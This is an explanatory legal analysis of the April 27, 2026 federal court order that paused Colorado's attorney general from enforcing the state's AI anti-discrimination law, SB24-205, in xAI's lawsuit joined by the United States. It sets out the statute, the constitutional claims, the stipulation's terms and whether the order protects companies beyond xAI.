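# The April 27, 2026 court order staying enforcement of Colorado's AI law

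## What was the Colorado AI law, and who had sued to stop it?

Senate Bill 24-205 (SB24-205), or the Colorado AI Act, was a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* described it as the first state law with that purpose. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. On April 27, a federal magistrate judge in Denver barred Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from starting to enforce it. The order came in a lawsuit that the AI company xAI had filed on April 9 and that the United States later joined on xAI's side.

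Magistrate Judge Cyrus Y. Chung issued the order on a stipulation, an agreement that the parties submitted to the court. A magistrate judge is a federal judicial officer who handles matters that a district judge refers and has limited power to decide them alone. The order stays, or pauses, both the lawsuit's deadlines and any new investigation or enforcement action by Weiser under the law. How long the stay lasts depends on a motion for a preliminary injunction, which xAI still had to file. Such an injunction forbids conduct while a lawsuit is pending, and a judge grants one only after weighing the likely merits of the case and the harms.

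### What SB24-205 required

The law's reach depended on how the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "high-risk" AI system, which was one that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. "Substantial factor" included any use of an AI system to generate content, a prediction or a recommendation about a person that then served as a basis for the decision. A landlord who turned down a tenant partly because of an AI-written summary of the application would have been using a high-risk system, even if the landlord made the final decision.

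The law's high-risk category excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded a list of ordinary technologies, including spreadsheets, spam filters, spell-checkers, and general chatbots whose terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The listed technologies lost this exemption if they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

The law defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people on protected grounds, including race, sex, age, disability, religion, national origin, limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. Because it included "impact," the definition covered unequal results that nobody had intended. Governor Jared Polis objected to this when he signed the bill, and xAI and the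 Justice Department later based much of their case on it. The word "unlawful" narrowed the definition, though the statute did not specify which impacts were unlawful.

The definition excluded some conduct. A company could use a high-risk system to test itself for discrimination, and it could use one if its only purpose was to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants so as to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The lawsuit centers on this second exception, the diversity exception. Its opponents often quote it without the words about a sole purpose or a pool.

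The law imposed duties on developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones. Both had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

For developers, most of the remaining duties concerned disclosure. A developer had to give its business customers documentation on the type of data used to train the system, the system's known limitations, how the developer had evaluated it for discrimination and what it had done to reduce the risk. It also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risks of discrimination. If it discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had at most 90 days to notify the attorney general and all known deployers. The same deadline applied if a deployer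 credibly reported that discrimination had occurred. Developers did not have to disclose trade secrets.

Deployers had more day-to-day duties. They needed a risk management program and an impact assessment for each high-risk system, and they had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days after a substantial modification. They had to tell people before using such a system to make a consequential decision about them. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to explain the principal reasons and let the person correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk program and the impact assessments if they met further conditions, including that they not train the system on their own data. The law treated insurers and banks as compliant if they were already subject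 to comparable rules on AI.

One duty applied whether or not an AI system was high-risk. A business offering a system meant to interact with consumers had to make sure those consumers knew they were dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

### Who could enforce it, and when

Only the attorney general could enforce SB24-205. Private individuals could not sue under it, although they kept their rights under other laws. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the penalty was $20,000 per violation, and the attorney general could also seek injunctions and legal fees. Because only the attorney general could enforce the law, xAI needed to sue only him, and a court order directed at him could halt public enforcement of the whole statute.

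The law gave businesses some protection in an enforcement case. If a developer or deployer had met the law's specific requirements, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A business also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

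The attorney general could also write rules to implement the law. When the Colorado Department of Law opened its informal consultation, it asked whether the definition of "substantial factor" was clear enough and which problems legislators should fix by amendment instead. The department noted that the bill's leaders had already committed to considering revisions. The April 27 order ties xAI's next deadline to the final adoption of the rules.

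The law's start date had already moved once. The Colorado General Assembly originally set it for February 1, 2026. Polis stated reservations when he signed the law on May 17, 2024, and within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said publicly that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and other officials asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. That August, Weiser called it "really problematic," and legislators met in a special session, where they considered a bill to replace most of the law with lighter transparency rules. According to xAI, they ended up only moving the start date to June 30, 2026.

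In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement without the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. No legislator had introduced it when xAI sued on April 9, and the session was to end in the second week of May. The state's own leaders wanted to change the law, but if they didn't, it would bind xAI in less than three months. The legislature repealed and replaced SB24-205 in May, before it could take effect.

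### xAI's six claims

xAI is a Nevada company with headquarters in Palo Alto, California. HR Dive, a trade publication, describes it as a subsidiary of SpaceX. Its main product is Grok, a large language model that it offers as a consumer chatbot and to businesses. It sued Weiser in his official capacity in the federal district court in Denver.

To challenge the law before it took effect, xAI had to show that the law would apply to it. It said it was a developer doing business in Colorado, with many registered users there but no offices. It also said Grok was a high-risk system because customers relied on it for consequential decisions, for example when recruiters screened resumes or mortgage brokers processed documents. xAI's consumer terms prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people, but its business terms do not expressly prohibit them. xAI said it was not a deployer, so its suit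 concerns only the law's requirements for developers.

The first of the complaint's six counts alleges that the law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. xAI argues that a developer expresses a viewpoint when it chooses training data, fine-tunes a model, writes its standing instructions and limits its answers, much as a video game designer does. It says it designed Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking," and that the duty of reasonable care would force it to retrain or constrain the model to fit Colorado's ideas of fairness. xAI also argues that the law discriminates by content, because it covers AI output about jobs and housing but not, for example, about protein folding, and by viewpoint, because of the diversity exception. It adds that Grok's users also have a right to receive unaltered answers. If a court agreed that the law regulates speech by content, Colorado would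 have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by showing that the law was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. xAI says the state could not, since civil rights laws already prohibit intentional discrimination in the same areas.

In its second count, also under the First Amendment, xAI argues that the disclosure duties compel speech. Courts apply a more lenient test to some factual disclosures in commercial advertising under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. xAI contends that this test does not apply because a report on how a company measures and reduces bias is not advertising and expresses a view on the disputed question of what counts as discrimination. The statute had a clause, relevant to both speech claims, providing that it imposed no obligation that adversely affected anyone's First Amendment rights.

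The third and fourth counts rely on the Commerce Clause, from which courts have derived limits on how far a state may regulate business beyond its borders. The third count concerns the law's reach outside Colorado. The law protected any "individual who is a Colorado resident," with no requirement that the person be in Colorado at the time. xAI gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state, where staff use Grok in a medical decision. xAI argues that the law could make it liable even though everything happened outside Colorado. The fourth count asks the court to apply a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. xAI cites the cost of altering Grok nationwide and the lack of legislative findings that AI systems were actually discriminating.

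In its fifth count, xAI argues that SB24-205 is too vague to satisfy the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. For example, xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes and whether a single consumer's report would be "credible" enough to trigger the duty to notify the state. It also objects that the same official would settle such questions by rule and choose whom to pursue.

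The sixth count mattered most for who else could enter the case. It invokes the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which generally bars a state from treating people differently by race unless it can satisfy strict scrutiny. xAI argues that the diversity exception gives a safe harbor to developers who build race-conscious systems and exposes everyone else to liability for unequal results. It also says Colorado identified no specific past discrimination that could justify this difference in treatment.

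xAI asked for declarations that the law was unconstitutional on these grounds, a permanent injunction against its enforcement, and legal costs. The injunction it requested would have protected only xAI. The headings of the counts also mention preliminary relief, but xAI filed no motion for it with the complaint. Weiser's answer was not due until June 12, and he had filed none by the time of the stay, so the court had only the challengers' account of the law before it.

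### The Justice Department's intervention

On April 24 the United States moved to intervene in the suit as a plaintiff alongside xAI. Nobody opposed the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel D. Domenico, the district judge in charge of the case, granted it the same day. His order appears on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

Under the federal rules of procedure, a court must let a party intervene if a federal statute gives it an unconditional right to do so and it asks in time. Domenico found that right in 42 U.S.C. 2000h-2, a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the United States join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of "general public importance." The acting attorney general had signed such a certificate, xAI had pleaded an equal protection claim, and the motion was timely because it came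 fifteen days after the complaint. The claims about speech, commerce and vagueness would not have let the government intervene this way. Domenico did not have to consider whether the federal government was right about the law, and he did not.

The Justice Department (2026) based its own challenge on equal protection alone and raised two objections, one of them to the duty to prevent unintended disparities. The federal complaint alleges that this duty "compels AI developers and deployers to discriminate," according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The government argues that a company that must monitor its results by demographic group, and is liable when they differ, will adjust its system until the results are equal. In the passage that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, the government applies this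 argument specifically to deployers, so its case extends beyond the developer provisions that xAI had challenged.

According to the news site Rocky Mountain Voice, the government's other objection was that the diversity exception makes identical conduct lawful or unlawful depending on which groups benefit. The government relied on Supreme Court decisions that require evidence of specific past discrimination before a state may use race as a remedy, and said no such evidence existed for an industry as new as AI.

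The intervention also followed from a policy the White House had announced four months earlier, in a December 11, 2025 executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." The order treats differing state AI laws as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. In its complaint, xAI quotes the order at length and says that Colorado's law was the only statute the order singled out. The order warned that Colorado's ban might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact. It also created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Weiser had criticized SB24-205, but he had said he would challenge the order if the administration used it to withhold federal money from Colorado.

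When the Justice Department announced its intervention, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate repeated the order's phrase about false results almost word for word. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, accused states such as Colorado of coercing technology companies into making products that advance "a radical, far left worldview." Weiser's lawyers entered their first appearances in the case the same day, and he and xAI jointly asked the court to pause both the lawsuit and his enforcement of the law.

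## What did Attorney General Weiser agree to, and why?

Weiser agreed not to enforce SB24-205 until 14 days after the court ruled on a preliminary injunction motion that xAI had yet to file. He also told the court that he did not intend to write rules under the law until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rulemaking was over. The April 27 order made the agreement binding but left out the statement of his intentions. He said he agreed because legislators might soon replace the law, and he did not concede that it was unconstitutional.

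### The filings of April 24

On Friday, April 24, the United States filed first. Its motion to intervene (document 12 on the docket) was public by 10:59 a.m. Denver time, when Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) appeared. Heather Kelly had entered an appearance as Weiser's first lawyer in the case by the time Domenico granted the motion in document 16.

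xAI's lawyers then filed the first joint motion (document 18) for xAI and Weiser, with a proposed order attached. The two parties asked the court to cancel the scheduling conference set for June 16, suspend the deadlines in the case and temporarily stay enforcement of the law. Domenico referred the motion to Magistrate Judge Chung the same day. The United States then filed the revised joint motion (document 22), making the same requests for all three parties. The docket doesn't include a reason for the revision. But the United States was already a party when xAI and Weiser filed without it, and a pause in the case would also delay the federal government's own claim.

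The revision may also have widened Weiser's promise. According to the Denver Gazette's *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), the April 24 motion stated that he would not start enforcement against xAI. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, also described a promise about xAI alone. Those accounts would fit a first motion limited to xAI and a revised one that covered everybody. However, *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* (Cole, 2026) described Weiser's filing with xAI as protecting AI companies in general. The order Chung eventually issued is not limited to xAI.

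The docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that Domenico granted only the intervention on Friday. On Monday, April 27, he referred the revised joint motion to Chung, who granted it that day and denied the first one as moot. Until then, Weiser's promise was an agreement between the parties that no judge had approved. The docket contradicts Cole's report that Domenico granted the standstill within hours.

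### His stated intentions and his promise

According to the revised joint motion, quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026), Weiser "does not intend to promulgate rules" until the legislative session ends and "does not intend to enforce" the law until after the rulemaking ends. Both statements also applied to any legislation that replaced or amended SB24-205.

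In the stipulation, Weiser separately agreed not to start an investigation or enforcement over violations alleged to have occurred up to 14 days after the ruling on xAI's injunction motion. Unlike a stated intention, which an official can change, a stipulation becomes enforceable once a court orders the parties to follow it.

Weiser's stated intention not to enforce the law and the stipulation also had different end points. If Weiser had adopted final rules on October 1, his stated intention would have expired that day. xAI would then have had 28 days, until October 29, to file its motion, and the judge would have needed time to read the briefs and perhaps hold a hearing. If the ruling had come on January 15, the stipulation would have protected conduct through January 29. Without the stipulation, xAI could have faced enforcement for its conduct in the months after October 1.

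*Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) required Weiser to do what he had stipulated. The order does not repeat either of his statements of intent. It mentions rulemaking only as the event that starts xAI's 28 days, and it sets no date for Weiser to begin or finish the rules. If he had started writing rules in early May, before the session ended, he would have departed from his stated plan without violating the order. Opening an investigation into a company's compliance with SB24-205 would have violated it.

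This difference matters more because the attorney general is changing. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November 2026 race for the office, as reported in Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. Weiser's intentions do not bind her, but the order should still apply when she takes over because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

Some news coverage conflated the two commitments. Law360's summary of *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) said that Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law while "state lawmakers complete rulemaking" and considered replacing it. This presented his intention as an agreement and omitted the injunction ruling. It also attributed the rulemaking to legislators, when it was Weiser's job. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, discussed the stay and Weiser's "voluntary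 commitment" under separate headings. Since formal rulemaking had not begun, the firm expected his commitment alone to delay enforcement well past June 30, regardless of the lawsuit's outcome.

### What xAI gave in return

xAI agreed to put off its request for a preliminary injunction. According to the Denver Gazette, it would file the motion within 28 days after the final adoption of rules under SB24-205 or a replacement. Without the deal, xAI would have needed a ruling by June 30, only 67 days after the joint motions, to be sure of protection before the law took effect.

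xAI might well have lost if it had needed a judge to block enforcement of Colorado's law. Cooper and colleagues note that xAI had sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law on transparency about AI training data. A federal district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction in that case, and the case was on appeal when Weiser made his agreement. The agreement protected xAI from enforcement in Colorado without requiring it to persuade a judge that it was likely to win.

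xAI kept all six of its claims and the option of amending its complaint, but it could no longer expect an early ruling on any of them. Its injunction motion had to wait for a rulemaking that Weiser's office controlled and that SB24-205 allowed but did not require. Weiser no longer had to answer the complaint by June 12 or defend the law against an injunction motion in the weeks before it took effect.

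The passages of the motion that StateScoop and Proskauer (2026) quote concern the timing of rules and enforcement. They contain no admission that SB24-205 violates the Constitution, and Chung made no finding on that question. The agreement also assumes that xAI will still have to argue for an injunction, which Weiser could oppose. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) told clients that the stay left open whether the law would take effect as written, whether legislators would change it, and whether a court would block it on constitutional grounds. Weiser did not postpone the law itself, since only the legislature could move the June 30 date.

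### The bill that might replace the law

The revised joint motion justified the pause by citing "the possibility that legislation replacing or amending SB24-205" would pass during the 2026 regular session. The session was due to end on May 13, less than three weeks after the filing. Legislators already had a draft to work from, which Polis's working group had published on March 17.

The draft would have repealed much of what xAI and the Justice Department were challenging. According to Cole, it dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the developer disclosures and the diversity exception. Baker McKenzie adds that it dropped the impact assessments and detailed risk-management programs.

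In their place, the draft would have regulated "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), but only where it "materially influences" a consequential decision, a higher threshold than SB24-205's "substantial factor." The draft excluded chatbots, content moderation, spell-checking and routine low-stakes decisions. People would get a notice when a business used ADMT in a decision about a job, a loan, a home or medical care. If the decision went against them, the business would have 30 days to explain it in plain language, and they could correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. Businesses would have to keep records for three years.

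The attorney general would remain the only enforcer, but a business would have 90 days to fix a violation before penalties applied. The start date would be January 1, 2027. Squire Patton Boggs, in the National Law Review, compared the narrower scope to California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the draft made a developer liable for discriminatory outcomes if the customer had used the system as designed. If the customer had modified the system, or used it in a way the developer did not intend, the customer would be liable instead. A company like xAI could therefore still have been liable under the draft, but it would not have had the duty of care that xAI challenges in its first claim.

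The governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the proposal. Still, no legislator had introduced it by April 24. By the following week, a second draft, from Senator Rodriguez, was circulating. According to the Denver Gazette, his version would have required the attorney general to adopt rules by December 31, 2026. It also specified which records developers and deployers would have to keep for three years, including change logs and notices of material updates. These recordkeeping requirements were already a point of disagreement.

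State Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of SB24-205, correctly predicted that legislators would pass a rewrite before the law took effect. She told Bloomberg Government that leaving a complex bill to the end of the session was "par for the course," and that SB24-205 itself had arrived late in the 2024 session. Squire Patton Boggs was less sure. It pointed out that Colorado can pass a bill in as few as three days, but that political disagreements had already defeated reform in two legislative cycles and a special session.

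### Weiser's earlier criticism of the law

Weiser had wanted to change SB24-205 since 2024, when he, Polis and Rodriguez signed an open letter about revising it. On May 5, 2025, he gave his reasons at length to a Colorado Senate committee considering a bill to amend the law.

Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the amendments inadequate. He recommended delaying the law by a year if legislators could not fix the remaining problems before that session ended, so that his office would not have to implement "a problematic law." He wrote that the legislature had passed SB24-205 quickly and that the law would have benefited from more time for reflection and feedback. He worried that acting too early would put Colorado at a competitive disadvantage. He also acknowledged that failing to address concerns about AI carried risks, and he blamed Congress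 for leaving those concerns to the states.

His most specific criticism was that, as more ordinary software uses AI, the duties on deployers would reach many organizations that were not prepared for them. He suggested that, as a first step, deployers could disclose that they were using AI in consequential decisions without having to carry out costly impact assessments. He wanted to exempt startups from the assessments altogether. He also said that if the amended bill passed as it stood, the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

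These objections have little in common with xAI's lawsuit. Weiser wrote about cost, workability and haste, and did not argue that the law violated free speech or equal protection. He thought it made more sense for developers to do impact assessments, because they create products for uses that could lead to discrimination, and he wanted enforcement to focus on them. xAI is suing as a developer, so it is challenging the part of the law where Weiser thought regulation made more sense.

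On the day of his testimony, Weiser also signed the joint letter with Polis asking for a delay until January 2027. The April 2026 agreement could not set that later start date, but it meant his office did not have to enforce the law that summer.

### Reactions to the agreement

The Justice Department presented the agreement as a surrender by Colorado. On May 1, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate called it a "huge win for the American people" in a post on X. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) quotes him as writing that Colorado "immediately caved and agreed not to enforce the law against ANY AI company."

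Weiser agreed to the pause on the day the federal government joined the case, which fits Shumate's account but is weak evidence that the intervention caused the agreement. Weiser's first motion was with xAI alone, and the two sides may have started negotiating earlier. He had also been asking for a delay for almost a year before xAI sued.

Cooper and colleagues raised federal pressure as a possible consideration. They suggested that Weiser, "already skeptical of the Act," might forgo enforcement and use the rulemaking to address industry's concerns and "mollify the federal government." They offered this as a guess and cited no statement from him.

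Cole called Weiser "a defendant who stopped defending" and stressed that no court had forced him to agree to the freeze. The complaint has some merit, since Weiser, the law's only enforcer, gave up enforcement indefinitely before any judge had found that xAI was likely to win. But he had not yet begun to defend the law in court, because his answer was not due for another seven weeks. He also had no enforcement to stop, because the law had not taken effect. The agreement left him free to defend the law later.

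The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit that advocates for civil rights, objected to the delay on behalf of the people the law was meant to protect. Travis Hall, its director for state engagement, told StateScoop that the delay could leave Coloradans exposed to "real and documented harms" from AI in decisions about their lives and livelihoods. He acknowledged that many groups were trying to improve the law through the legislature, but insisted that its basic protections against discrimination by opaque systems had to survive and that it was "well past time" to put them into effect. His concern would have been most serious if the session had ended without a new bill, because SB24-205 would then have taken effect on June 30 with nobody able to enforce it.

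The argument for the pause was that the legislature might make the litigation pointless. Baker McKenzie attributed the joint request to the possibility of "legislative developments overtaking the litigation." Without a pause, the parties would have spent May and June arguing over the duty of care and the diversity exception, and a judge might have ruled on them just as legislators repealed both. A win would then have been worth little to xAI, which would have had to start again against the new law.

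This reasoning fully supports only a short pause, because the parties would know by mid-May whether SB24-205 had survived the session and could have returned to court then. They chose to wait for final rules as well, which could take many more months. A practical argument for the longer wait was that the rules could clarify terms xAI was attacking as too vague, and so change what the court had to decide.

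## What does the order say, and whom does it protect?

The April 27 order is just over a page long, with four numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1 bars Weiser from enforcing the law over conduct up to a certain date. Paragraph 2 sets xAI's deadline for its injunction motion, paragraph 3 pauses the rest of the lawsuit, and paragraph 4 disposes of the first joint motion. Chung did not specify which companies the order protects. Most law firms read it as covering every business subject to SB24-205, while some accounts said it protected only xAI. The wording supports the broader reading, but a company outside the lawsuit could have trouble getting a court to enforce the order against Weiser.

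### Paragraph 1 and the protected period

In paragraph 1, Chung ordered that Weiser "shall not initiate enforcement," including by opening an investigation, for alleged violations "that occurred or may occur on or before 14 days after the date" of the ruling on xAI's motion. Because the cutoff applies to the date of the violation, Weiser cannot wait for the protected period to end and then pursue companies for what they did during it.

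Suppose a judge rules on March 1, 2027, and the protected period runs through March 15. If a lender fails to give an applicant a required notice on March 11, Weiser's office cannot open an investigation into that failure, even after March 15, as long as the order stands. If the lender leaves out the notice again on March 21, the order does not cover that violation, and the office could start investigating the next day. It could probably also ask for records from before March 15 if they bore on the later violation, because paragraph 1 restricts which violations the office may pursue and does not mention evidence.

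The 14-day period applies whether the judge grants or denies xAI's request for an injunction. If the judge denies it, companies have two weeks to comply before their conduct exposes them to enforcement.

This wording gives companies more certainty than an ordinary injunction might. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court did not decide whether a state could penalize conduct that occurred under an injunction if a higher court later overturned the injunction. Justice John Paul Stevens thought a federal judge could not grant that kind of immunity, while Justice Thurgood Marshall thought courts should presume that an injunction grants it. The dispute is less pressing in Colorado because Weiser agreed to a limit that depends on when the violation happened.

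Several accounts missed this point because they described the order as barring Weiser from acting "until" a date. The newsletter *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) quoted most of paragraph 1 but replaced the words about when a violation occurred with "until 14 days after the court rules." Proskauer and McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) paraphrased it similarly. Under that wording, the state could pursue the lender's March 11 violation on March 16.

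Under the "until" version, a company that left out 100 notices during the protected period could owe $2 million, at $20,000 per violation, if a court counted each notice separately. Under the order as Chung wrote it, the attorney general could not seek any of that money. Bloomberg Government and Baker McKenzie (2026) both correctly described the protection as depending on the date of the violation.

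The 14 days in the order extend a much longer stay, but other reports described them as the whole stay. JetStream Security's *Colorado Hits Pause on Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), which drew on a Law360 report, said that Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI "for 14 days after the court rules." The Denver Gazette wrote that he would not start enforcement for violations "within 14 days" of the ruling. Taken literally, these accounts would have let Weiser enforce the law from June 30 until the ruling, the period when xAI most wanted protection.

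### Paragraph 2 and xAI's deadline

Paragraph 2 requires xAI to file its injunction motion "within 28 days after final adoption of rulemaking" to implement SB24-205 or "any legislation" that could replace or amend the law. If necessary, xAI must also file an amended complaint by then. It would need one to challenge a replacement law, because its original complaint challenges only SB24-205.

The sentence is awkward, and readers disagreed about what starts the 28 days. According to Bloomberg Government and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado’s Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling* (2026), either final rules or the passage of new legislation would start them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) quoted the paragraph without the words about rulemaking. The firm concluded that xAI had to file by June 11, 28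 days after Polis signed the replacement law, SB26-189, on May 14.

The better reading is that only final rules start the 28 days, and that "any legislation" refers to the law those rules implement. A deadline "28 days after any legislation" would not specify whether to count from passage, signing or the effective date. The docket also fits this reading, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists nothing between the April 27 order and a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. June 11 passed without a motion from xAI, a request for more time or an objection from Weiser. McDermott and Squire Patton Boggs (2026) also tied the deadline to final rules.

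The phrase "within 28 days" sets a deadline, so xAI could file the day after Weiser's office adopts the rules. The protected period might then end almost a month sooner than some firms implied. Those firms correctly counted the 28 days from the rulemaking but treated them as a waiting period. *AI Regulatory Roundup* reported that xAI would not file "until 28 days after" the rulemaking, and so did the law firm Buchalter in its Colorado chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

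The deadline also applies only to xAI. Paragraph 2 does not mention the United States, and the order sets no deadline for its claim, although Fisher Phillips told clients that the Justice Department had to file a motion too.

Paragraph 1 protects companies from enforcement of legislation "enacted during this legislative session," meaning the 2026 regular session, while paragraph 2 covers any legislation that may replace or amend SB24-205, with no time limit. If legislators had instead passed a new law in a special session that August, the deadline for xAI's motion would have depended on the rules for that law, but paragraph 1 would not have stopped Weiser from enforcing the law. xAI would have had to negotiate another agreement or ask the court for help before its motion was due.

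The same gap could matter in 2027 if legislators add a new duty to the law. The attorney general could then argue that the duty comes from legislation outside paragraph 1 and can be enforced immediately. The order does not explain the narrower wording. The parties were probably thinking of the bill they expected within three weeks, and Weiser probably did not want to promise leniency toward laws nobody had yet drafted.

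### Paragraphs 3 and 4

Paragraph 3 cancels the June 16 scheduling conference and stays "all case management and other deadlines" until the court resolves xAI's motion. The parties therefore no longer had to file the proposed schedule that was due a week before the conference. The lawsuit could resume once the court ruled, while companies would remain protected from enforcement for another two weeks.

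Paragraph 4 denies the first joint motion as moot because the revised motion had made it unnecessary. Some accounts suggest that the first motion contained a promise about xAI alone. If it did, Chung did not adopt that promise, because he granted only the revised motion.

### Does the order protect only xAI?

Paragraph 1 bars enforcement of the law for violations that occur during a protected period, without specifying which companies the bar covers. Chung mentioned xAI in the same sentence, as the party whose motion would determine when that period ends, and again in paragraph 2. He could have written "enforcement against xAI" if he had wanted to limit the bar to that company.

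Most of the lawyers who wrote about the order assumed it covered everyone. Baker McKenzie described a short-term reprieve for businesses that develop or use AI systems subject to the law. Fisher Phillips wrote that the order protected employers from investigations and penalties, and Proskauer told employers they had "welcome clarity." Squire Patton Boggs called the law "effectively frozen," and Buchalter, in Chambers, treated the stay as a general pause. Cole and Assistant Attorney General Shumate reached the same view from Weiser's promise, and NTD reported Shumate's post about "ANY AI company." None of the five law firms explained why an order in xAI's lawsuit would protect their clients.

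The reading that the order protects only xAI comes mainly from how the Denver Gazette and Cooper and colleagues described the April 24 filings. Cooper and colleagues advised other developers and deployers to keep watching the case to find out whether they would have to comply. JetStream Security's summary also mentions only xAI. None of these accounts quotes language from the order that limits its protection to xAI. Two motions were dated April 24, and Cooper and colleagues did not say which one they were describing.

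The xAI-only reading has better arguments than these reports. A court normally decides what the parties before it owe each other, and xAI's complaint asked for an injunction to protect xAI. On this view, Chung had no need to write "against xAI," because nobody else had requested protection. He also found that a stay "does not negatively impact nonparties." That finding is easier to accept if Weiser could still enforce the law against every other company, because a stay covering all companies would leave Colorado's job applicants and tenants, who are also nonparties, with no official able to enforce the law on their behalf.

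I would not put much weight on that finding, though, if the question were only what the order forbids.

Chung did not explain it, and judges in that court routinely consider the interests of nonparties before they pause a case. The revised motion is better evidence of what the parties wanted, because Weiser's statement of intent, as StateScoop quotes it, does not distinguish xAI from other companies. That statement and the plain wording of paragraph 1 make it more likely that the order covers companies generally.

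### Could a company outside the lawsuit rely on it?

Even if Chung meant to protect every company, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* raises doubts about whether he could. Three district courts had barred the federal government from applying President Trump's order on birthright citizenship to anyone in the country. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that these universal injunctions probably exceeded the power Congress had given federal courts. It reasoned that Congress modeled that power on the practice of English and early American courts, which gave relief only to the parties in a case.

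The Court allowed a judge to give a plaintiff complete relief, even if other people benefit too. Its example was a person who sues a neighbor over loud music at night. The only way to help that person is to order the neighbor to turn the music down, which also helps everyone else on the street. Colorado's law is different, because Weiser could choose not to enforce it against xAI and still investigate xAI's competitors. xAI might argue that it also needs protection for its customers, since businesses could stop buying Grok if using it exposed them to penalties. That argument would not help a rival developer or a hospital that uses another developer's software.

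*CASA* concerned a federal policy, but the Court's reasoning was about the powers of federal judges, so it also matters in challenges to state laws. In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), the Court had already narrowed an injunction against an Idaho law to protect only the plaintiffs while the state appealed.

The main reason to treat the April 27 order differently from the injunctions in *CASA* is that Weiser asked for this limit on his own powers, whereas the government fought those injunctions. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve a consent decree, a settlement that becomes a court order, even if it gives broader relief than the judge could have awarded after a trial. The decree must still resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction and stay within the general scope of the case. A pause in enforcing the statute that xAI is challenging plausibly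 meets those conditions.

The comparison is imperfect because the Cleveland decree settled a case, while the April 27 order only postpones one. A critic could also argue that the parties' agreement cannot give a judge a power that Congress withheld. *CASA* did not address agreed orders, so that question remains open. All three parties asked for the order, including the Justice Department, which had argued against universal injunctions in *CASA*. None has a reason to appeal, so the courts may never answer the question in this case.

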